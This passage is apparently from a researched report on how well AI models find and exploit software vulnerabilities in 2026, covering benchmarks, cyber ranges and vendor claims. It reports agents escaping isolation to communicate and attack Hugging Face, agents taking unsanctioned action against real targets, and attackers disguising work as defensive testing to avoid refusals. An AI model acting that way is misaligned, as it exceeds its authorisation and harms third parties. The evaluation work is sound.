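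The ratio should be much lower when a search has to produce a crash. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in FFmpeg, because a sanitizer confirmed each memory error automatically. Flaws that don't cause a crash can't be checked this way. Even for confirmed bugs, someone has to decide how serious they are and whether two reports describe the same one. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers, and the run costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg don't appear to include the contractors' pay.

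Patches also need checking. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers spent two person-weeks on the simple agents' patches, which at $100 an hour would have cost about $8,000, more than 20 times the model fees.

Running a second tool may not make findings easier to check. AI security tools agreed on just 5% of their findings (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). This could mean most of the findings are wrong, or that each tool finds real bugs the others miss. Either way, someone who runs two tools will have nearly twice as many findings to check, with few of them reported by both.

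Project Glasswing, Anthropic's larger effort to find and fix flaws in important software, faced the same bottleneck. The security firm VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers (Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI Metric*). VulnCheck calls human triage a "rate-limiting step". If each finding cost $500 in model fees, the total would come to about $6,200 per reported finding. Many of the unreported findings may still be waiting for someone to check them, so they are not necessarily false.

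A searcher's average cost should include failed searches, which are easy to overlook because people rarely publish them. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes one by the company behind Theori's commercial security products. The company spent 25 hours and $350 using the best model then available to look for a critical zero-day in V8, and didn't find one.

### Prices in late 2026

Xint repeated the test as new models came out. In July 2026, a model found the V8 bug for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, less than an eightieth of the cost of the earlier failed run. The bug wasn't in the models' training data.

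However, Xint chose a target that it knew contained a critical bug, and it tested seven models. The $4.24 is the cost of a successful run by one of them, not the total cost of the test. An attacker who didn't know where to look would also have to pay to search code without such a bug. The result is strong evidence that this bug became much cheaper to find, but weaker evidence about the average cost of finding a new one.

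The cost of finding a vulnerability depends on how often runs succeed as well as on token prices. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A run that reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $20, about the same as the average OpenBSD run in the spring. If the newer model finds a bug in one run out of 100 instead of one out of 1,000, the expected cost of finding one falls from $20,000 to $2,000. Having a person check the report would cost the same as before, so it would make up a larger share of the total.

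## Whether success at finding bugs carries over to exploitation and intrusion

The AI Cyber Challenge systems only had to trigger bugs and patch them. An attacker has to turn a bug into a working exploit and often break into a network. Finding bugs cheaply helps attackers less if models are bad at these later stages.

### Why the later stages are harder

A crash is an immediate, unambiguous sign that an input has triggered a bug. A system can therefore test millions of inputs, using a sanitizer to catch memory errors, and lose only computing time on the ones that fail.

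Exploit developers have to work without a sanitizer, because it would stop the program before the attack could go any further. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt the ordinary programs in their *ExploitGym* benchmark without sanitizers. In a normal build, a memory error may have no visible effect, or may crash the program in a way that doesn't help an attacker.

The developer then has to get past protections meant to keep a bug from becoming an attack, such as address randomization and the *stack canary*, a secret value that the program stores in memory and checks later so that it can shut down if an overflow has changed it. V8 also has a *heap sandbox*, which confines many memory errors to the area that holds a web page's own objects.

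An exploit developer can practice on a private copy of the software, but an intruder rarely has a copy of the network. If a stolen password fails, it might be out of date or might work on a different machine. Each step of an intrusion depends on earlier ones, and a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

### From a crash to an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the V8 benchmark described earlier, measures how far a model gets from reaching a bug towards running its own code. Lee and Brumley gave nine models 41 known bugs and the patch for each, and left V8's normal protections on. Each model had three attempts of 300 turns per bug and got credit for anything it achieved in any of them.

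| Stage reached (of 41 bugs) | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Got information or access outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

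Success at triggering bugs was a poor predictor of success at the later stages. Opus 4.7 triggered about two-thirds as many bugs as Mythos Preview but never escaped the sandbox.

Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the weaker models, which often stopped with turns left. In the runs that reached each stage, Mythos Preview needed an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to get outside it. These figures don't support Lee and Brumley's claim that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. The 206-turn average is close enough to the 300-turn limit that Mythos Preview may have run out of turns on some bugs.

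The benchmark also provides some of the missing feedback, since a model can submit its work any number of times and see which stages it has passed. A human developer can test the same things in a debugger, but that takes more effort and leaves more room for error.

Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 successes for Mythos Preview, because it includes a second version of the test with extra prompts during the run. It also describes an exploit that worked almost every time, for a bug whose published exploits worked only some of the time. Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one try. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

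ExploitGym shows how much protections such as address randomization and V8's heap sandbox matter. It switches them off by default. Under those conditions, with one two-hour attempt at each of the 898 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (off → on) | V8 (off → on) | Linux kernel (off → on) | Total (off → on) |
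|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With the protections on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost more than 80%. Some of that loss is probably due to chance, since a model that solved a task once might fail a second time under the same conditions. But the protections clearly stopped most of the exploits.

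The low totals don't reflect only a lack of skill, because nobody knows how many of the 898 bugs can be exploited. Time also limited the strongest model, Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, it was still adding successes well past two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses very hard targets but measures only the first stage, finding bugs. It collects 344 serious bugs in V8, the Linux kernel and Firefox's JavaScript engine. The prompt includes the source files to search, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but not the cause or the triggering input. It also bans fuzzing. The model has 90 minutes to produce a crash, and GPT-5.5 did so for 201 bugs (58%).

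GPT-5.5 ran in Codex on all three benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of the stages on V8 bugs.

| Benchmark | What GPT-5.5 received | What it had to do | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Files to search, type of flaw, expected error | Trigger the bug | 49 of 103 (48%) |
| ExploitBench | The patch | Trigger the bug | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| ExploitGym | A triggering input | Run its own code, protections off | 27 of 185 (15%) |
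| ExploitGym | A triggering input | Run its own code, protections on | 3 of 185 (2%) |
| ExploitBench | The patch | Run its own code, protections on | 1 of 41 (2%) |

The bugs, time limits and numbers of attempts differ, but those differences are too small to explain a drop from 48% or 76% to 2%. In spring 2026, a model that could trigger most V8 bugs could hardly ever exploit one under normal conditions.

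This gap has since narrowed quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by the summer, the best models could exploit an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench bugs to run their own code. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The GPT-6 results described earlier also suggest that the gap has narrowed, although GPT-6 Astra did much worse on a version of ExploitBench with newer bugs. The exploitation bottleneck was therefore largely a limit of earlier models, at least for known bugs.

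### When the model also has to find the flaw

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a particular bug to work on. Ulysses, an engineered system for attacking web applications, was tested without that help. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 25 real applications with known vulnerabilities. The system had the source code and could send requests to a running copy of each application. It had to produce an effect that an outside checker could confirm, such as reading a protected file.

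Ulysses succeeded on 10 of the 25 applications when given the public advisory, which named the type of flaw, the affected component and the expected effect but did not explain how to carry out the attack. Without the advisory, it succeeded on 4. With a list of warnings from a conventional code scanner, it succeeded on 3, apparently because much of its effort went into sorting through false leads.

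Oke and colleagues conclude that finding the flaw is the main bottleneck and that Ulysses "reliably" exploits a flaw once it knows the location. "Reliably" is too strong, because Ulysses failed on 15 of the 25 applications even with the advisory. Each condition also had only one run per application, so chance could account for part of the difference between 4 and 10 successes.

Still, the result suggests that the balance between finding and exploiting bugs is different for web applications than for V8. Many web attacks need only one or a few well-chosen requests, and testers often confirm the flaw by sending them, as in XBOW's tests. Exploiting a V8 bug takes many further steps after the bug is known.

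Skill at finding bugs can also help with exploitation, because an attacker can choose the bug that is easiest to exploit. ExploitGym counts a success only if the model uses the bug it was given, but Mythos Preview took control of the target through a different bug in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in another 90. Usually the model found a more useful bug near the original. In a few cases it concluded the original was unexploitable and searched for a new one, sometimes with a fuzzer. These tasks used old versions of software with the protections off, so alternatives were probably easier to find than in current software.

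Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests whether a model can both find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and exploit them to steal funds in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. In this setting, the transfer of funds gives the model a clear sign that an exploit has worked.

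The most realistic of these tests is FrontierCyber, by Irregular. It gives the model a security goal on current software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no known route. Some goals require finding a zero-day and exploiting it. GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of the 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite".

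In one case, GPT-6 Astra found a new memory bug in a widely used database and used it to run its own code on the server. In another, it did the same inside a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. FrontierCyber is strong evidence that a late-2026 model can sometimes find an unknown bug and exploit it, although GPT-6 Astra failed on 62% of the goals.

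### Simulated networks

AISI built two cyber ranges to measure intrusion. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, up from an earlier estimate of 14. "Cooling Tower" requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI runs the models in a simple harness with up to 100 million tokens.

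The gain of up to 59% from a tenfold larger token budget was far from enough to finish the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If it kept gaining about six steps for each tenfold increase, it would need more than 40 billion tokens to complete them all. This is a rough illustration, because the steps aren't equally hard. In the best run reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those represented only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of human work.

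Newer models finished the attack without a larger budget. Mythos Preview was the first, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later updated GPT-5.5's count to 3.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Average steps |
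|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Best result by summer 2026 | 7 of 10 | 28.5 (average for the leading US models) |
| Kimi K3, a downloadable model | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

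The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI found that the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra later completed the harder Zero Energy range too.

Exploit-writing scores are a poor guide to performance on these ranges. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, yet UK AISI and CAISI found that it couldn't run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench bugs. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the range but was far behind it on ExploitBench. An attacker can presumably get into a weakly defended network through openings such as exposed passwords and badly configured services, without breaking a hardened program like V8. Intrusion has more steps than exploitation, but the steps may be much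 easier.

AISI's two original ranges have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. This makes a large difference over a long attack, because if an intruder had a 3% chance of being noticed at each of 32 steps, it would reach the end unnoticed only 38% of the time. It also couldn't retry failed steps as freely as a model can in these ranges.

Irregular's tests suggest that evading detection is a separate weakness, one that doesn't necessarily improve as models get better at hacking. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, and success on smaller network attacks reached 100%, but evasion barely improved. The evasion scores are rough because those tasks were part of a set of only 22.

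*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports similar problems on ranges with defenses. Models could sometimes change their attack code to get past protection on individual machines, but they still left warning signs. They also missed hidden entry points, struggled with long chains of steps after getting in, and performed very differently between runs. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attacks by the models of the time as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Results from unmonitored ranges are therefore good evidence about badly monitored networks but weak evidence about well-monitored ones.

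### Real systems

AISI used a model to find a real attack path, with no planted flaw, on its own research platform. The path combined five separate steps to give an ordinary user access to other users' data, and the model found it for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, which is a better measure of what the search cost.

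Attackers have also put models into engineered systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes operators who built a coordinator around a commercial coding agent and passed the work off to the model as defensive testing. Like ARTEMIS, the system served partly to avoid refusals.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that models can break into a real company's systems without a person directing them at that target. It doesn't give a success rate, and few evaluations run close to 700 agents against one target.

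AISI had a smaller incident that month. In 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action on its own, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Some agents targeted real people and organizations. These were attempts, so they are better evidence of what the models would try than of what they could achieve.

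Most vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded by mid-November, and attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400. The share has stayed about the same while the total has more than doubled, so the number exploited has probably doubled too.

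The 1.4% shows that the number of bugs found is a very poor estimate of how many attacks will follow. It doesn't measure how many of these flaws a model could exploit, because attackers have no reason to use most flaws. Many affect obscure software or give little access, and one good exploit can work against thousands of victims. The figure also leaves out some attacks because they go unnoticed.

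### Where engineering adds most

Lee and Brumley tested how much the harness matters for exploitation by running GPT-5.5 in three setups. The first used their simple harness. The second added prompts for the model to submit its work, wrap up or keep going. The third replaced the simple harness with Codex.

| GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench | Control inside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
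|---|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 13 of 41 | 0 of 41 | $51 |
| Simple harness with extra prompts | 22 of 41 | 0 of 41 | $67 |
| Codex | 20 of 41 | 1 of 41 | $10 |

The better setups helped a lot in the middle stages, and Codex cut the cost by 80%. But neither brought another model close to the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited in the simple harness. The extra prompts also reduced Mythos Preview's total from 18 to 16. They halved the number of bugs on which Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. The choice of model mattered more than these changes to the harness for turning a known V8 bug into an exploit.

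A system built for exploitation might still add more than Codex did. Wang and colleagues gave their agents no specialized exploitation tools and suggest that such tools could raise success rates. No one has published a result on either benchmark for an engineered system comparable to Atlantis.

On web applications, the clearest benefit of engineering is in checking results. When Oke and colleagues let agents judge their own exploits on a set of small, artificial test cases, 19% of the successes a simple agent claimed were real, compared with 42% for Ulysses without its outside checker. With the checker, Ulysses reports only exploits that produced the expected effect. For anyone working through hundreds of suspected flaws, the checker could save more time than a small improvement in finding them.

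With each of three models, Ulysses also found more of the real flaws than the simple agent did. Ulysses tests several possible attacks at once, while the simple agent follows one line of work. Both had 300 seconds per test case, but Ulysses's parallel agents could use more tokens in that time, so part of its advantage may come from using more tokens.

The ARTEMIS study is still the best direct comparison for intrusion, but much of the engineered system's lead over Codex may have come from running longer. A specialized harness also isn't enough by itself. Incalmo, a study of attacks across several machines cited by Lee and Brumley, found that existing open-source systems couldn't complete such attacks with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within about a year, newer models were completing AISI's corporate range in a simple harness.

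Engineering therefore probably adds most when a system has to search a large codebase or network and decide which of many leads are real. The evidence is stronger for code, where a checker can confirm a crash, than for networks, where it comes mainly from ARTEMIS. Engineering seems to add least when the bug is already known and the system only has to write the exploit.

Evasion could become an exception, because an engineered system could limit how often its agents act or block actions likely to set off an alarm. These controls might help more than a new model if stealth continues to improve as little as it did in Irregular's tests. Apparently nobody has published a comparison of an engineered system with a plain agent on a defended network.

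## How far competition and vendor claims can be trusted

Most results for engineered systems come from the companies that sell them or the laboratories that train the models. A company's claim to have found 1,000 vulnerabilities may be true and still be weak evidence of the model's ability, depending on what else the company discloses.

### What a claim needs to disclose

The builders should say whether they chose the targets in advance. A company that searches 100 programs and describes only the five where it found something will make its system look far better than it is. Readers need the total number of attempts for the same reason. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs.

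False positives and duplicates can inflate a bug count, as when Lacrosse proved one bug more than 1,200 times. Severity matters because some flaws let an attacker take over a server, while others only crash a program under unusual settings. If people picked the targets or threw out weak reports, they deserve part of the credit. Measuring headroom requires comparing the result with the model's published assessment, which nobody can do unless the builders name the model version.

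The credibility of a finding also depends on who checked it. Software maintainers are usually the most convincing judges, because they know the code and gain nothing by accepting a false report. Confirmation by the vendor's own staff or by the system itself is much weaker evidence.

The table shows how much of this information each kind of claim usually provides. The last column covers *CVE records*, public entries that give a vulnerability a standard ID number.

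| | Refereed competition | Bug-bounty ranking | Vendor benchmark | Laboratory announcement | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets chosen in advance | Yes | No | Yes, often by the vendor | Sometimes | No |
| Total attempts | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| False positives | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Duplicates | Yes | No | Rarely relevant | Sometimes | Mostly removed |
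| Severity | Rarely | No | Rarely | Usually, often the model's own rating | Usually |
| Human help | Yes | No | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Model version | Partly, because systems mix models | No | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Who checked | Organizers | Companies that receive the reports | The vendor | The laboratory, hired firms or maintainers | Usually maintainers |

The AI Cyber Challenge does best on this list, even though its published totals changed after the announcement. But the outages in the final showed that a well-refereed result can still be a poor measure of capability. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Carney says the scoreboard is "not an accurate representation" of the teams' potential.

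### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's leaderboard in 2025. HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points, which they gain when companies accept their reports and lose when companies reject them as invalid. The ranking rewards accuracy to some extent, but it also rewards volume, and an automated system can submit far more reports than a person. Researchers choose their own targets, and the ranking doesn't show how many they attacked without success.

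Ziegler writes that XBOW submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities. A company that receives a report may already know about the flaw or consider it harmless, so the number accepted could be much lower. Ziegler doesn't give that number or break the submissions down by severity or type. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell whether XBOW earned its rank by reporting serious flaws or minor ones.

Ziegler says people reviewed the reports for compliance before submission but took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. If the reviewers also held back weak reports, doing so would have improved XBOW's accuracy and rank. Ziegler doesn't say how many reports they held back, if any.

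Ziegler also cites the ranking as evidence against the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks on their own. But he concedes that this conclusion was about complete attacks, from first access to stealing data, while XBOW works within limits agreed with the target. The ranking is good evidence that XBOW found real flaws in live websites, but weak evidence about its ability to carry out intrusions, and it can't show how much of the success came from any particular model.

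### The 2024 test against human testers

XBOW also says that its system matched a leading human tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) describes the experiment behind this claim. XBOW paid penetration-testing firms to write the 104 web-hacking tasks that later became its public benchmark. It then hired five professional testers and gave them 40 hours to solve as many as they could.

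| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| XBOW | 85% |
| Principal tester, the most senior | 85% |
| Staff tester | 59% |
| All five testers combined | 87.5% |

The design has two strengths. Outside firms wrote the tasks, so XBOW couldn't choose ones that suited its system, and no model could have seen the solutions in training. XBOW beat all five people on the easy and medium tasks but lost to the principal tester on the hardest ones.

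The comparison of times is much weaker. Forty hours was the testers' time limit, and de Moor doesn't say when each of them solved their last task. Twenty-eight minutes for 104 tasks is about 16 seconds per task, so XBOW must have worked on many tasks at once, while a person works on them one at a time. Total computing time or cost would be a better measure of XBOW's effort, but de Moor gives neither.

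Ziegler's word "assessment" also overstates what the testers did. In a real assessment, testers explore a system that may have no serious flaws, judge which findings matter and explain them to the client. In this experiment, everyone knew that each task had a solution, and the flag showed when they had found it.

XBOW's score was surprisingly high for 2024, but De Moor doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts per task. On the public version of the same benchmark, plain Codex with GPT-5, a model released a year later, averaged only 67.3%. XBOW's engineering may have greatly improved a weaker model's performance, but XBOW may also have made several attempts at each task or tuned its system on similar tasks. The published details aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

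### Big Sleep and AISLE

Big Sleep is a bug-finding agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In August 2025, Google announced that the agent had found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software such as FFmpeg. According to Google, the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert reviewed the findings before Google reported them. The list showed that the agent could find flaws in real software, but it didn't include the number of failed searches, so readers couldn't use it to work out how often the agent succeeded.

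AISLE, a security company, has more outside confirmation for its claims. It announced that its system had found all 12 vulnerabilities in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort also credits the system with three of four in September 2025 and five of seven in April 2026. OpenSSL's developers accepted these flaws as real, so the counts are fairly trustworthy.

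"All 12" refers to the flaws that people reported in time for that release, not to all the flaws in the code. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits at least one of the 12 to a researcher outside AISLE as well. AISLE notes in its press release that its own researchers also validated all 12.

AISLE's most interesting claim is that it found vulnerabilities in curl when competitors' systems were finding none. On August 24, 2026, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, posted that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), curl's security team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Fort stresses that Stenberg's post was public before AISLE had any results, so AISLE couldn't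 have picked a weak baseline afterward.

However, the zero came after earlier AI searches of curl, including some by Mythos and Codex Security, and the maintainers had been fixing what those searches found. It therefore doesn't mean the two tools never found flaws in curl. Fort doesn't name AISLE's model or give the number of runs, so AISLE may have searched much harder. The result shows that code can still have flaws after a leading model reports none, but not that the same model would have found them in a better harness.

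People also did a lot of the work. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) says several AISLE engineers spent much of a year on curl, and that this led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found. He praises the accuracy of the findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them.

### Project Glasswing and the VulnCheck review

Anthropic discloses more about Project Glasswing than most vendors do about their own work. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most of the partners' results appear only as a combined total, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated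 vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported findings patched | 6% | 12% |

In November, VulnCheck published a critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), using Anthropic's public ledger of 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries leaves 5,276. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, according to the ledger. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed and had yet to report the remaining 193, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

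Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,276 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that some may be false. Poireault wrongly describes all 5,276 as validated.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with the dashboard, which shows 629 patched findings, including fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported findings. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends the review by advertising its products.

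The ledger's count of duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November because Anthropic discovered that it had been counting many bugs more than once and corrected its totals. VulnCheck misreads this rise too, taking it as a sign that other people had found the same bugs while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise is not evidence that outsiders found the bugs first.

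VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%. Outside firms hired by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 findings, only 17% of the candidates, and judged 6,009 to be valid. They prioritized the findings that looked most serious. The rate also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

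The models also rate their findings as more severe than people do. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. Cornelißen relays a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-numbered vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. At the 1.4% exploitation rate for all recorded vulnerabilities, the number would have been about six. But the low number doesn't show that the flaws were harmless, because the project aimed to get them fixed before attackers could use them.

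Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on November 11. Five days later, the company announced shorter disclosure deadlines without mentioning VulnCheck's review.

### What curl's maintainers say

For a while, open-source projects received many AI-generated reports of bugs that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that such reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Every recent report to curl involved AI to some extent, and most are accurate and demonstrate the problem well. But the reports are far too long, and AI tools are still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, though Stenberg says human reporters are too.

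In May, a Mythos scan of curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Three of the others described documented behavior, and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mostly marketing, but also that AI tools find flaws much better than traditional code analyzers.

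A larger test followed in November, when curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email from a free Anthropic scanning service it had signed up for. The service sends findings to open-source maintainers without human review. Anthropic started it because it couldn't check its findings fast enough. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) appeared in October.

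| Initial verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The figures come from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) and reflect the maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45 reports. VulnCheck published its review while the maintainers were still working through the reports, and reported that they had rejected 19 of 34. The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

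Of the curl reports, 91% identified a real bug and 11% identified a vulnerability. The first figure is close to Anthropic's 94.2%. Applied to all 37,966 candidates, Anthropic's rate would mean about 35,800 valid findings, while curl's 11% would mean about 4,200 vulnerabilities. Neither rate is likely to hold for all the software Anthropic searched. Curl is unusually well tested, and its maintainers had recently become stricter about calling a minor flaw a vulnerability.

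Accurate reports can still overwhelm a project. By late spring, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In October the project began handling minor flaws in public so more people could help. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers are overloaded and that over 90% of submissions in the last few years were clearly below high severity.

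### Errors in both directions

Companies have a commercial reason to publish their successes, and accounts of failed searches like Xint's are rare. The published results therefore make the systems look more reliable and cheaper than they are.

CVE records confirm that a flaw is real, but they don't show how many attempts it took to find. The threshold for accepting a report also varies between projects and over time. If curl's maintainers had judged the 45 reports by their earlier standard, they might have accepted more than five.

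Secrecy also hides real findings. Researchers normally wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw to give maintainers time to fix it, so public records lag behind what models can do. Companies that find flaws in their own products may fix them without telling anyone. Among Glasswing's partners, Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Such results don't necessarily appear on Anthropic's dashboard. There are also confirmed findings that Anthropic hasn't had time to report.

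A low number of patches is weak evidence that a model is bad at finding bugs, because the number depends heavily on how fast people can check and fix the bugs it finds. Counting unreviewed candidates overstates the model's ability, because some of them are false or trivial.

Anthropic reduces the secrecy problem by publishing a *hash* of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from the full report, and changing the report would change the code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. Part of the reason is that different searchers increasingly find the same bugs. Both measures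 will help outsiders check the successes, but they won't show how many runs failed, because a search that finds nothing produces no hash.

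## Using the open-sourced competition systems to test models

All seven teams in DARPA's final have released their systems' code, so an outside evaluator could replace a system's 2025 models with a current one and count how many more bugs the system finds. But most of the systems need a lot of work before they run at all. Outsiders can't run this test on XBOW's or AISLE's system, because the companies keep their software private.

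### What is available and whether it runs

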